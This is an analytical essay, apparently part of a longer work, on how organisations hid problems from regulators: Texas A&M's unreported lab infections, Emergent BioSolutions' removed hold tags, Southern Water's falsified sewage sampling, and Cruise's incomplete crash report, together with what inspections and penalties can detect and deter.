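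## Unreported infections and hidden contamination in pathogen and vaccine stocks

Stocks of pathogens and vaccines are harder to check than FirstEnergy's claims about its reactor, which inspectors could have tested by examining one large object. The stocks consist of thousands of containers that staff fill, move, use and destroy, so the regulator depends on the operator's records to know what the containers hold and on the operator's reports to learn that something has escaped or gone bad. Texas A&M University did not report that a researcher had been infected by a bacterium she handled at work. At Emergent BioSolutions, which made Covid vaccine ingredients and supplies anthrax vaccine to the government's Strategic National Stockpile, employees removed warning tags from two containers shortly before government inspectors toured the plant.

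### What pathogen laboratories must record and report

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", bacteria, viruses and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola virus, that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture regulate the laboratories that hold them. Under the rules that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) summarised in 2007, a laboratory must register each agent, the building that houses it, the people who may handle it and the purpose of the work. The FBI vets those people, and a "responsible official" at the institution answers for compliance.

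The regulations also require each laboratory to keep an accurate, current inventory of the agents in long-term storage. The inventory must include how much the laboratory acquired and from whom, where the stock is, and who removed or returned any of it and when. The laboratory must also log everyone who enters the rooms where staff use the agents. In principle, an inspector can use these records to trace the history of any vial.

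After a theft, loss, release or occupational exposure, the laboratory must notify one of the two agencies immediately and send a written report within seven days. The CDC may inspect without notice and copy any relevant records. One of its officials told Congress in 2007 that in practice it visited every three years, or more often if a laboratory changed its agents. The news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported this testimony in *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*.

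### The infections at Texas A&M

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M helped with an experiment that sprayed *Brucella* into a chamber. The bacterium infects livestock and causes a flu-like illness in people that can become severe. She usually worked on tuberculosis and had no training in *Brucella*. Investigators concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes while she was cleaning the chamber in loose-fitting glasses. She fell ill more than six weeks later, and a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on 16 April. She told the university, which did not report the infection to the CDC.

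That same month, three other researchers tested positive for exposure to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, as the Dallas Morning News (2007) later reported. The university did not report those results either.

CDC inspectors had made a routine visit on 22 February, 13 days after the accident, and recorded 47 shortcomings in the facilities. They could not have found the infection, because nobody yet knew about it, but they also missed that the university was spraying *Brucella* without approval. They had planned their inspection around the university's own account of its activities. GAO explained that because the university had not told the CDC about the spraying, the inspectors had no reason to check the training and risk assessments for it.

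In November 2006 GAO staff, who were studying the growth of such laboratories, met university officials and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew of the incidents were present, and none mentioned them. The infection came to light only because the Sunshine Project, a small Texas group that monitored biodefence research, obtained university records under the state's freedom of information law. The university notified the CDC in April 2007, a year after the diagnosis.

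The CDC inspected that month and sent a team of 18 in July. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists what they found, including the following:

- Three vials of a select agent were missing from the stock that one research group used.
- Staff had carried out experiments, including some with *Brucella*, that the CDC had not approved.
- On at least seven occasions, people without approval had access to select agents.
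- The university kept poor logs of who entered the laboratories, and its list of laboratory workers did not match the names on file at the CDC.
- Records of the repairs and changes made after earlier inspections were deficient.

GAO adds that infected animals were missing too.

### Whether the university concealed the infections

University officials said they had believed they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure, which could explain their silence about Q fever. The university regularly measured antibodies in the blood of staff who worked with *Coxiella*. A raised level suggests that a person has encountered the bacterium but does not show when or where. One worker had previously worked in a Chinese laboratory where it was present. Another claimed that an exposure many years earlier had kept the level high. The CDC still attributed the results to exposure at Texas A&M.

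The university then told the CDC that it would count an exposure only once symptoms appeared, and it stopped reporting cases in which raised antibody levels were the only sign of infection. Only about half of people infected with Q fever show symptoms, so this definition would leave out the rest. But the university stated its position openly, so this later dispute was about what a rule meant. In January 2008, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture published guidance that covered raised antibody levels, and the CDC said that waiting for symptoms would violate the regulations.

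The same defence fails for the *Brucella* case. A state laboratory had confirmed the illness, and the university knew of it and had to report it to the CDC. A year's silence counts as concealment if the responsible people knew of that duty, and the evidence on this is mixed. They said nothing when GAO asked them directly. The biosafety officer also gave GAO an investigation report dated 17 June 2006 that discussed incidents from 2007, and the university never explained the discrepancy. On the other hand, the same officer said that he had no training in biosafety, and he did not know what his role as deputy to the responsible official required.

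Officials who did know the rules had a reason beyond embarrassment to keep quiet about the infection, because a truthful report would have revealed to the CDC that an unapproved worker had taken part in an unapproved experiment. In the earlier inequality, *r* is what an operator loses by reporting an incident, and here it would have included the consequences of every other violation the report exposed. An operator with many undisclosed problems therefore has more to lose from reporting any one of them.

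### Counting the stock

According to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems*, Texas A&M called the missing vials an "inventory issue" and pointed out that the laboratory typically held 35,000. Three missing vials would be a very low error rate if inspectors had counted all 35,000, but the CDC found the gap in one research group's stock. Even a low error rate would leave a risk of theft, because a thief could grow more bacteria from a single vial.

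A reconciliation count compares the stock on hand with the stock expected from the records. If a log shows 120 vials in January, 30 added, 45 used and 10 destroyed, the freezer should hold 95. If the counter finds 92, either three vials are missing or the log is wrong. The counter should also pick vials from the freezer and look for them in the log, because a search that starts from the log will miss any vial that nobody recorded.

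Such a count reveals a stock error but not its cause. A technician may have thawed three vials and forgotten to record it. Notebooks, door logs and sterilisation records can help narrow down the possibilities. Honest mistakes usually produce surpluses as well as shortages, whereas false records tend to err in whichever direction suits the operator. An entry altered just before the count, or a manager's email from months earlier that mentions the gap, would be evidence of concealment. The count therefore works best without notice, so that nobody can adjust the log or the stock beforehand.

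Inspectors seldom have time to count everything. Checking a sample can show a regulator that record-keeping is poor, but it can't rule out a single theft. If 1% of a laboratory's 35,000 entries are wrong, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only three vials are missing, a random check of 1,000 has about an 8% chance of finding any of them, and the inspector would have to check more than 7,000 to have an even chance.

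The CDC inspected the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for two weeks in September 2008 and found problems with its inventory records. The Defense Department later halted the laboratory's work until staff had done a full count of the stock. In June 2009 *The Washington Post* reported that they had found more than 9,000 vials not listed in its database. The surplus did not mean that anything had escaped, but nobody would have noticed if one of those vials had disappeared.

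Counting containers also doesn't show what is in them. The FBI linked the anthrax letters of 2001 to a flask at Fort Detrick that originally held 1,000 millilitres of liquid with 30 billion spores per millilitre. GAO explained that someone could have removed liquid and replaced it with water. A concentration test might not have detected the loss, because the normal error in counting spores could hide the removal of up to 5% of the liquid. For the full flask, that is 50 millilitres, or 1.5 trillion spores. GAO concluded that no available technology allowed completely effective inventory control of living material.

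### Suspension and settlement

On 20 April 2007 the CDC ordered Texas A&M to stop its *Brucella* work in the affected laboratory and all experiments that released select agents into the air. It extended the order to all select-agent research on 30 June, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The CDC had never before suspended an entire institution's select-agent work. The extension came three days after the *Dallas Morning News* described the unreported Q fever cases. The CDC had known of those cases since April, so publicity may have influenced its decision.

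In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million to settle a case brought by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Its president said it would pay promptly in the hope of ending the suspension, which had lasted seven months, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). The case summary in HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins* lists unapproved experiments, unapproved access, inaccurate inventory records and the failure to report exposures. The university denied liability, and the settlement did not assign a separate amount to the failure to report.

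The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that Texas A&M's fine was a record for select-agent violations, that most earlier fines were between about $12,000 and $50,000, and that the university had first proposed $10,000. The regulations allowed $500,000 per violation, and an HHS spokesman counted more than a dozen violations, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. The fine could therefore have exceeded $6 million.

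The university finally paid a hundred times its first offer, probably in part because of the suspension. The president gave another reason, which was to show other institutions what to expect. A suspension stops the hazardous work until the operator corrects its failures, and it costs the operator more the longer that takes, with no cap on the total.

But suspension can also discourage reporting. GAO lists the fear of losing research or funding among the reasons that laboratories keep accidents quiet. If the regulator suspends every laboratory that has a serious accident, even if the laboratory reported it, suspension raises *r* and makes hiding more attractive. To avoid this, the regulator could suspend only the affected work when a laboratory reports promptly, and suspend all work when a laboratory hides something.

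Later settlements do not suggest that HHS consistently charged more for dishonesty. A Missouri company paid $110,000 in 2009 over three unauthorised transfers of select agents. The HHS OIG alleged that the company had also given the CDC documents indicating that two of the transfers had not yet happened, when it already had the agents. Counting the agents in the company's freezers would have exposed the discrepancy. An Arizona university paid more, $165,000, for failings that included inaccurate inventory records, according to HHS OIG's *Arizona Research University Agreed to Pay $165,000*. The cases differ in other ways, so the amounts are only a rough guide to the penalty for a false document, but they would give a laboratory little reason to expect a large extra penalty for lying.

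The CDC also had few people to look for false records. According to GAO's figures, it had 25 inspectors for 415 registered high-containment laboratories in 2004 (about 17 laboratories per inspector) and 28 for 1,362 in 2008 (about 49 per inspector). The CDC official who testified in 2007 said that inspectors needed to interview more staff and read a wider range of documents, which takes more time at each site.

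### Contaminated vaccine at Emergent

In May 2020 the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to support the manufacture of two Covid vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis described what followed in *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). The Democratic majority staff of two House committees wrote the report from internal emails and from briefings by the companies and agencies involved.

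The FDA, which regulates medicines and vaccines as well as medical devices, had inspected the plant in April 2020. It found untrained staff and areas that were not separated well enough to prevent contamination. In June it told Emergent that the plant was not ready for commercial production. Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine there in July anyway, and Johnson & Johnson's later in the year. In an internal document prepared before an FDA visit that September, Emergent warned, "Our risk is high!"

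Microbes contaminated seven AstraZeneca batches in October and November 2020. On 5 March 2021, Johnson & Johnson got an abnormal test result from a batch of its vaccine ingredient made in February. Further tests showed that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated the batch. Johnson & Johnson's test had served as a check on Emergent's own assurances.

Emergent told HHS about the cross-contamination on 26 March, three weeks after the first abnormal result. Four days later BARDA, the federal agency funding the work, asked about possible causes. An Emergent executive suggested replying that the company would share details through Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary once the investigation was over. That reply would have left BARDA's questions unanswered until then, though a contract manufacturer might have good reason to route answers through its customer.

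### The hold tags

The clearest evidence of concealment dates from 11 February 2021, about three weeks before the abnormal result. It was the last day of an FDA visit, and about an hour before the inspectors' tour, Emergent employees removed bright yellow "hold tags" from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine ingredient. The tags meant that some of the batch had a possible quality problem. Employees put them back that evening. Four days later, an outside consultant working for Emergent wrote in an email that their understanding, "based on the entirety of what I observed and was told", was that the tags had been removed to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention to the containers. Several senior managers, including the plant's senior director of quality, knew about the removal.

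The consultant inferred a motive, and the committee staff did not link these containers to the batch that later failed its test. Still, the timing is hard to explain innocently, because employees would have had no reason to put the tags back the same day if Emergent had resolved the quality question.

A hold tag is part of the plant's stock records because it marks a container whose contents nobody may use yet. Removing it makes the container's recorded condition wrong, even though the quantity is correct. An inspector who only walked through the room would have noticed nothing unusual, but one with the quality department's list of holds could have looked for each container on it and found two without tags. This is the same kind of reconciliation as a count of vials, provided that the list is accurate. To hide the missing tags from this check, employees would have had to alter the list as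 well, and each additional false record increases the chance of getting caught.

Emergent spokesman Matt Hartwig denied that the company had knowingly misled the FDA or its partners. He told ABC News that Emergent had often invited FDA staff to the plant when no inspection was required (Bruggeman and Pezenik, 2022, *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds*). He also said that Emergent and Johnson & Johnson had themselves told the FDA about the cross-contaminated batch. In the statements ABC News quoted, he gave no other explanation for removing the tags.

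### Doses lost and sanctions imposed

The committee staff counted about 390 million lost doses by May 2022. Three months later, in *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), the committees raised the total to 525 million.

| Doses lost | Vaccine and period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 240 million | Both vaccines, late 2020 to April 2021 | Emergent stopped production of the batch, or the batch failed quality checks |
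| 60 million | AstraZeneca, made before the pause of April 2021 | Passed the expiry date in quarantine |
| 90 million | Johnson & Johnson, August 2021 to February 2022 | Production stopped, or Johnson & Johnson rejected the batch |
| 135 million | Johnson & Johnson, same period | Judged unusable after one batch failed inspection |

Contamination accounts for only part of the total. Some batches failed because of faulty equipment, and many of the expired AstraZeneca doses came from batches that the FDA had cleared for export or was still reviewing. Emergent, which had previously put the dose count at 75 million, objected to the count because a batch that never completes production cannot be reliably converted into doses. Counting batches avoids this problem. Before the pause, 13 of the 24 Johnson & Johnson batches failed. After production resumed, Emergent made another 15, and none were usable.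 The committees said that no compromised batch went into finished doses released from the plant.

The government permanently stopped AstraZeneca production at Emergent's Bayview plant in April 2021, paused Johnson & Johnson production until late July and withheld further payments. HHS ended the contract that November. Emergent kept the $330 million it had received and lost more than $320 million in remaining payments. HHS could have terminated the contract for default. It instead agreed to end it "for convenience", which does not require the government to prove fault, because it wanted to avoid a long legal fight.

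These measures responded to poor manufacturing. Neither committee publication mentions a fine or prosecution over the hold tags. One customer, Johnson & Johnson, reacted more directly, giving notice three weeks after the May 2022 report that it intended to end its agreement with Emergent. A senior Johnson & Johnson representative told the committees that the hidden tags "signaled a shift from capability to misconduct". If other suppliers believe that customers will forgive incompetence sooner than deceit, the loss of future business can work as a penalty for concealment, but only after somebody makes the deceit public.

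### What the FDA can demand

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA officers enter a drug factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and presenting a written notice. They can present the notice on arrival, so the company has no legal right to advance warning. In a factory that makes prescription drugs, officers can inspect records, files, processes and controls that bear on whether the products break the law. The inspection excludes financial and pricing data, most personnel data and some research data. Officers can take samples if they leave a receipt. Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to demand drug manufacturers' records before an inspection or instead of one, so inspectors could arrive with a list of held batches and check it against the shelves.

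In 2012 Congress made it much more expensive for a company to keep inspectors out and accept the penalty. A drug now counts as adulterated if its manufacturer delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to allow one. Adulteration usually means a fault in the product or how it was made, but under this rule the FDA can treat a drug as illegal to sell because the company obstructed inspectors, without proving any defect. Examples of obstruction in the agency's guidance include barring inspectors from part of a site and holding back records without a reasonable explanation. The potential loss is the value of everything the factory makes, so unlike a fixed fine, it grows with the size of the business.

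The rule is better suited to obstruction than to deception. Emergent let the FDA's staff into the room but changed what they would see there, and it is debatable whether that "limits" an inspection. The rule may not have applied at all, because the committee staff describe the February event as a site visit rather than an inspection. Federal law also makes it a crime to conceal a material fact from a government agency by a trick or scheme, and prosecutors used that statute against the Davis-Besse engineers. To use it in Emergent's case, they would have to prove that the people who removed the tags acted knowingly and willfully.

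The FDA was also reluctant to use its powers fully. Peter Marks, who ran its vaccine centre, told committee staff that the agency had given Emergent some leniency, even though the plant still fell short of manufacturing standards in February 2021. "Shame on us", he said of the assumption that an experienced manufacturer would produce good vaccine. Stopping the plant during a pandemic would have delayed vaccine that the government urgently wanted. When a regulator depends on an operator's output, its threat to suspend production is less credible, so the operator has less to fear whether it reports a problem honestly or is caught hiding one.

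### Whether unannounced inspections find more

The FDA usually inspects American drug factories without notice but has often given foreign ones weeks to prepare. In a pilot in India in 2014 and 2015, it switched to short notice or none. The share of inspections that ended in its most serious classification, "official action indicated", rose by almost 60%, according to the journalist Katherine Eban's *Bottle of Lies* (2019).

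This is a relative increase, such as from 10 inspections in every 100 to 16. If unannounced inspections raised the detection probability in the same proportion, from 0.10 to 0.16, the concealment penalty needed in the earlier $2 million example would fall from $18 million to $10.5 million. However, the FDA did not assign factories to the two methods at random, as researchers did in some of the inspection studies covered later. It may have sent different inspectors or chosen factories that seemed more suspect during the pilot, and either could explain some of the rise.

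In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on recent pilots in India and China. It said it carried out about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year. It found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign factories, even though they had advance warning. This shows that weeks of preparation fail to hide many serious problems. The comparison does not measure the effect of notice, because the factories differ in other ways and the FDA directs inspections towards those it considers riskier. Unannounced visits matter most for problems that a company can correct or cover up quickly, such as a backdated log or a missing label.

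Inspectors who come unannounced may arrive when there is little to see. The FDA's visit to Bayview in July 2021 was of limited use because production had not restarted, and the agency postponed a fuller inspection that October partly because of manufacturing delays.

Arriving unannounced might not have exposed the hold tags either, because the inspectors were already on site and the employees needed only an hour's warning of the tour. To catch the employees, the inspectors would have had to choose the rooms themselves, go there immediately and bring the list of held batches.

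## Southern Water: falsified sewage samples and obstruction of officers

Southern Water, which treats sewage in Kent, Sussex, Hampshire and the Isle of Wight, took its own samples for the regulator. Its staff had more warning than Emergent's, because they often knew a day or more ahead when the next sample was due. Between 2010 and 2017 they used this warning to ensure that treatment works likely to fail a test had nothing to sample. In 2016 employees also turned away government officers who came for records, and a court convicted some of those employees.

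### How water companies test themselves

Two regulators oversee sewage in England. The Environment Agency issues a permit for each treatment works and prosecutes breaches. Ofwat, the economic regulator, limits what companies charge and adjusts their income according to performance. Until 2009 the Agency sampled the treated wastewater, or effluent, that companies released into rivers and the sea. It then handed that job to the companies under a scheme called operator self-monitoring, which requires them to test the samples and report the results at least every quarter.

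Ofwat's decision to penalise Southern Water explains how this worked at the company (Ofwat, 2019). About 300 of its 365 works had permits with numerical limits, and a works failed if too many samples exceeded them. Ofwat based financial penalties on the number of failures. Under the terms agreed for 2015 to 2020, Southern Water owed £1.866 million for every 0.1 percentage points by which its share of compliant works fell below 97.7%, up to £16.8 million a year. With about 300 such works, it could lose about £6 million for each further failure below that threshold.

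### How a works ran dry on sampling day

Sometimes a works really has no effluent to sample, for example at a small site outside busy hours or during maintenance. Under the self-monitoring rules, a "no flow" visit counted as a pass and nobody had to come back. Southern Water's staff exploited this rule by creating artificial no-flow events:

1. They worked out the sampling date. The Agency's guidance told companies to keep the schedule from operational staff, but Southern Water's employees circulated lists of when samples were due. The company also had to take separate samples under a European directive, and it scheduled these so regularly that they gave 24 hours' notice of a self-monitoring visit. "Osm always taken after urban", an employee wrote in 2015, using the short names of the two programmes.
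2. They kept effluent away from the sampling point. They took wastewater to another works by tanker, recirculated it within the site, diverted it early into storm tanks or switched off the pumping stations that fed the works.
3. The sampler found nothing to collect, and the company misrepresented the reason to the Environment Agency.
4. The visit counted as a pass, so the works stayed off the list of failures that went to both regulators.

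A staff report from February 2013 noted that tankers were at Warnham to stop the flow and would continue to do so "until a sample is taken". The writer expected the sample that week, probably the next day. The company recorded a no-flow event on 26 February. Earlier samples had failed, so another bad result would probably have made the whole works fail.

The method worked only if staff knew the sampling date in advance. If samplers had come on random days, staff would have had to hold back the flow all year to be sure of avoiding them, which would have been expensive and hard to disguise. Changing how no-flow visits were counted would also have removed the incentive. Under the European programme, a no-flow visit led to a new date, so emptying the works only postponed the test. Southern Water began rescheduling its self-monitoring samples in the same way in January 2018. Rescheduling needs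 no new equipment, unlike automatic monitors.

### What a demand for records uncovered

In early 2017 Southern Water told Ofwat that the Environment Agency was investigating its data. Ofwat opened its own investigation and in June used its access powers to demand documents, including board papers. That November, while collecting archived emails for its reply, the company found signs of the manipulation. It hired outside lawyers, who searched about 3 million emails and attachments, and it told Ofwat about the manipulation in March 2018. The device maker Becton Dickinson also searched its own files because a regulator had intervened.

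Southern Water then reviewed 584 no-flow events from 2010 to 2017. It judged 99 highly likely to be artificial and another 71 probably so. Because this classification relied partly on emails and tanker records, it could have missed cases that left little trace. Counting the suspect visits as failures raised the number of failing works from 5 to as many as 12 for 2013–14, and from 2 to 6 for 2015–16.

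Ofwat concluded that senior managers in the wastewater division had colluded to hide the works' performance and that some employees had felt pressured to take part. The board may not have known. In April 2016 it heard that the company had achieved its best compliance in 15 years, which the former chief executive attributed to good operations and targeted investment. No employee used the whistleblowing procedure. The first page of the policy warned in bold type that anyone whose disclosure proved malicious or misleading would face disciplinary action.

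### The price of the false results

Southern Water avoided £75 million in performance penalties by misreporting, so its customers paid higher bills. In October 2019 Ofwat set a penalty of £37.7 million, or 6.7% of the company's wastewater turnover, but reduced it to £3 million in return for compensation to customers. The company agreed to give current and former customers about £123 million over five years.

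However, the company would have owed £91.2 million of that, adjusted for the delay, even if it had told the truth. Lying cost it another £34.7 million, made up of £31.7 million in further rebates and the £3 million penalty. Part of this also punished the company for failing to maintain its works. Even if all of it counts as a penalty for concealment, the inequality from the first section implies that honest reporting would have seemed cheaper to the company only if it put its chance of being caught above 72%. The law capped Ofwat's penalty at 10% of turnover, about £55.9 million, and at that maximum the required chance would still have been 62%.

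Ofwat had also fined Southern Water £20.3 million in 2008, almost all of it for deliberately misreporting customer service data. Staff were creating artificial no-flow events by 2010 at the latest.

### The £90 million fine

The Environment Agency prosecuted Southern Water for a different offence, releasing untreated sewage. The company pleaded guilty to 51 counts covering 2010 to 2015. *Southern Water Sentencing Remarks* (Johnson, 2021) records 6,971 unlawful discharges at 17 sites, lasting 61,704 hours in total. Mr Justice Johnson put the volume at between 16 and 21 billion litres.

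The offences also involved false reporting. The works at Eastchurch, on the Isle of Sheppey, had to treat 219 litres a second before it diverted any excess to its storm tanks, but somebody had fixed a board across the inlet channel that cut the flow to perhaps 100 to 130 litres a second. The storm tanks overflowed into the environment 257 times in six years, while the company consistently reported no spills to the Agency. Southern Water also did not report a 20-hour spill in November 2014 at Diamond Road, a sewer overflow near the Whitstable oyster beds. However, shellfish samples taken the next day, which the company did not control, contained high levels of *E. coli*, and the Agency then found the failure in the site diary.

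The judge built up the fine as follows.

| Step | Running figure |
|---|---|
| Guideline starting point for a deliberate offence by a large company that caused the most serious category of harm | £1 million |
| Multiplied by 2.5 because the company's turnover was about £880 million | £2.5 million |
| Raised for previous convictions, unreported spills, financial motive and obstruction of the investigation | £7 million |
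| Reduced for remorse and remedial work | £6 million |
| Applied to each of 16 treatment works, with £3 million added for Diamond Road | £99 million |
| Plus £36 million for the estimated benefit of the offences | £135 million |
| Less one-third for the guilty pleas | £90 million |

The £36 million estimate is income Southern Water received for sewage treatment it did not carry out. The company had argued for about £1 million, based on the costs it saved. Concealment raised the fine, but the judge combined unreported spills and obstruction with two other factors, so a company deciding whether to hide a spill could not tell from the sentence how much concealment had added to the fine.

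### Officers who came for records

The Agency told the court that it had never met such obstruction from a company of this size. Employees would not let Agency officers take documents that the officers had a legal power to seize. They cited health and safety to stop officers walking around sites unaccompanied and refused to answer questions. They acknowledged that they were committing offences but said they were following instructions from managers or the company's solicitor. An in-house solicitor had written to the Agency that staff were not to communicate with its officers "under any circumstances".

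A court convicted five employees of obstructing officers in July 2016, and two of them won their appeals, according to the Morning Star. The trial took place in 2018, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Three convicted for blocking sewage leak probe* (2019), but attracted little attention until the following year. The maximum penalty was a fine, and none of the three whose convictions stood had to pay one, according to The Guardian. The court acquitted Southern Water. Johnson nevertheless counted the obstruction against the company in 2021, because it had failed to ensure that its staff cooperated.

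Withholding records has also been cheap for companies. In 2021 the Environment Agency began its largest criminal investigation, into possible permit breaches at more than 2,000 treatment works run by all the sewerage companies in England. During that investigation it prosecuted Anglian Water on three counts of failing to provide records it had demanded under the Environment Act 1995 (Local Government Lawyer, *Water company hit with first of its kind conviction*). A magistrates' court convicted the company on one count, fined it £25,000 and ordered it to pay £25,000 in costs, according to the Environment Agency's *Anglian Water Services Ltd fined £50k* (2024). It was the Agency's first such conviction of a water company. Anglian Water (2024) emphasised its acquittal on the other two counts and said the judge had criticised the Agency for not answering letters about how the company proposed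 to supply the data. The dispute may therefore have been partly about how to provide the records, but a fine of that size would probably do little to deter a company whose records could expose it to a penalty of millions.

### The Water (Special Measures) Act 2025

Parliament responded with the Water (Special Measures) Act 2025. Since April 2025, anyone who obstructs an Environment Agency investigation of a water company has faced up to two years in prison. Directors and managers can also be guilty if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Under the old penalties, an employee risked little by obeying a manager's order to withhold a file. The new penalties give employees a strong reason to refuse such orders and managers a reason not to give them.

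The Act also lets Ofwat ban performance-related pay at companies that fall short of its standards. In June 2025 the government announced that the new rule barred bonuses for ten executives at six companies, including Southern Water. This power is easier to use than the threat of prison because Ofwat does not have to prove that an executive committed a crime. It also addresses a motive Southern Water identified when it acknowledged that its incentive schemes might have encouraged senior managers to avoid performance penalties improperly.

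Southern Water was sentenced in July 2026 for offences committed from 2019 to 2021. This time the company had cooperated fully, according to Johnson (2026), in *Environment Agency v. Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks*, so the sentence did not test the obstruction powers. The same judge fined it £7,127,083 for sewage discharges and other permit breaches at Margate and Broadstairs. Three of the 13 counts concerned failures to notify the authorities within the required time, but he set one fine for each pollution event and imposed no separate penalty for those counts.

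The late reporting may have saved the company money. After a discharge in July 2019, Southern Water took 32 hours to notify the Agency effectively. By then two tides had passed, and it was hard to establish what the sewage had done. The Agency argued that the harm belonged in the second of the guideline's four categories. The judge could not find more than minor harm to the criminal standard of proof, and he accepted that the lack of evidence might partly be due to the failure to report. He fined the company about £604,000 for the event. His table of adjusted figures gave a fine of £1,637,500 for harm in the higher category. If a prompt report would have produced the missing evidence, the delay saved Southern Water about £1 million. A separate fine for late notification would have to exceed that saving to make prompt reporting worthwhile. The 2025 Act instead requires companies, as they install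 monitors on emergency overflows, to publish discharges within an hour.

### Who should pay

Southern Water's customers can't move to another sewerage company, and they depend on its investment for cleaner beaches. Ofwat limits what the company can charge, so the company can't simply add a fine to bills. It may postpone repairs instead. Johnson accepted in 2026 that any fine would probably come out of money meant for important investment, but he did not reduce the fine for that reason. The fine was £10.7 million before the discount for guilty pleas, less than 1% of the £1.16 billion the company had spent on capital projects the previous year.

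The objection was stronger in 2021, when the fine before the discount was about 10% of the company's net assets. The company's barrister described a cycle in which poor performance led to offences, weaker credit and further financial trouble. Johnson agreed with the description but said other criminals get caught in cycles too. He said that if the fine threatened the company's future in its current form, this was an acceptable consequence of its record. He also hoped that losses would prompt large investors to insist on compliance. Rebates are fairer than fines to customers who were overcharged, because the money goes to them instead of the Treasury. But rebates don't solve the investment problem, because the company has to pay either way.

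It is hard to judge whether the £90 million fine worked, because four of the five main incidents in the 2026 case happened before it and the fifth came less than three months afterwards. The judge saw only slight evidence of improvement since 2021. Smaller fines had plainly failed, as the company had 168 convictions and cautions by then.

The case for personal liability is strongest where years pass between the offence and the punishment. Ian McAulay was chief executive when the court imposed the £90 million fine, and he apologised for it, but he pointed out that he had joined in 2017, after the offences (McAulay, 2021, *Southern Water Court Sentencing 9 July 2021*). A manager who expects to have left before the punishment has little to fear from a fine on the company, but can still face a criminal charge after moving to another job.

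The obstruction cases also exposed a weakness in personal liability. Prosecutors could easily prove who had refused to hand over documents, and the people convicted were employees who said they were obeying orders. The board of directors was several layers of management above the treatment works. Johnson was sure it knew the company's systems were inadequate, but not that it knew about devices such as the board at Eastchurch. Making executives liable for neglect reduces the need to prove they gave an order, but if the courts interpret neglect narrowly, an executive could still be safer not knowing what staff do when inspectors arrive.

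Prosecuting individuals also cannot recover what the company gained. Imprisoning the managers who arranged the no-flow events would have left Southern Water with the £75 million it had avoided paying. A regulator therefore needs company penalties to take back the gain and personal penalties to deter the people who make the decisions.

The 2025 Act's prison terms cover obstruction of investigators, whereas the staff who emptied treatment works falsified the routine results sent to both regulators. The Environment Agency has started criminal proceedings against Southern Water and a number of former employees over self-monitoring, according to its *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water*. The charges include an older offence, conspiracy to defraud, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. They remain allegations unless a court upholds them.

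## Cruise: a crash report that left out the worst part

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company in San Francisco owned mostly by General Motors (GM), gave its federal regulator a complete video of a crash but filed a written report that omitted that the car had dragged a woman. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit the woman after another driver knocked her into its path. The car stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, but nobody mentioned it when the company briefed three regulators that day.

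Much of the evidence comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. the woman was crossing a street against the signal when she paused in front of a Nissan, which hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the next lane, where the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the first collision. The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that analysed the Cruise car's data, concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

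After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, depending partly on where it judged the impact to be. The car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, moved off again and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped because one of its wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

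The Nissan's driver was therefore mainly responsible for the first part of the event, and Cruise's technology for the dragging. An account that ended when the Cruise car hit the woman left out the dragging, which was the part a regulator of driverless cars most needed to know about.

### Who knew, and when

At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity warned colleagues in an online incident channel with 77 members that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the movement was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, had been available since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert staff to it until 6:28.

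The leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the initial collision and did not mention the Nissan. Overnight, before they knew about the dragging, communications staff had drafted a line for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept giving reporters this line into the afternoon, after senior members of the team knew it was false. The company also continued to show journalists a shorter video that ended before the dragging. An employee said the leaders were inclined not to share more "unless we're backed into a corner".

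### What each regulator saw and heard

Cruise planned to be more open with regulators. Its staff would play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. As they prepared to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". They chose the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". But their prepared answers included the claim that Cruise had "not identified a fault" in the car's response.

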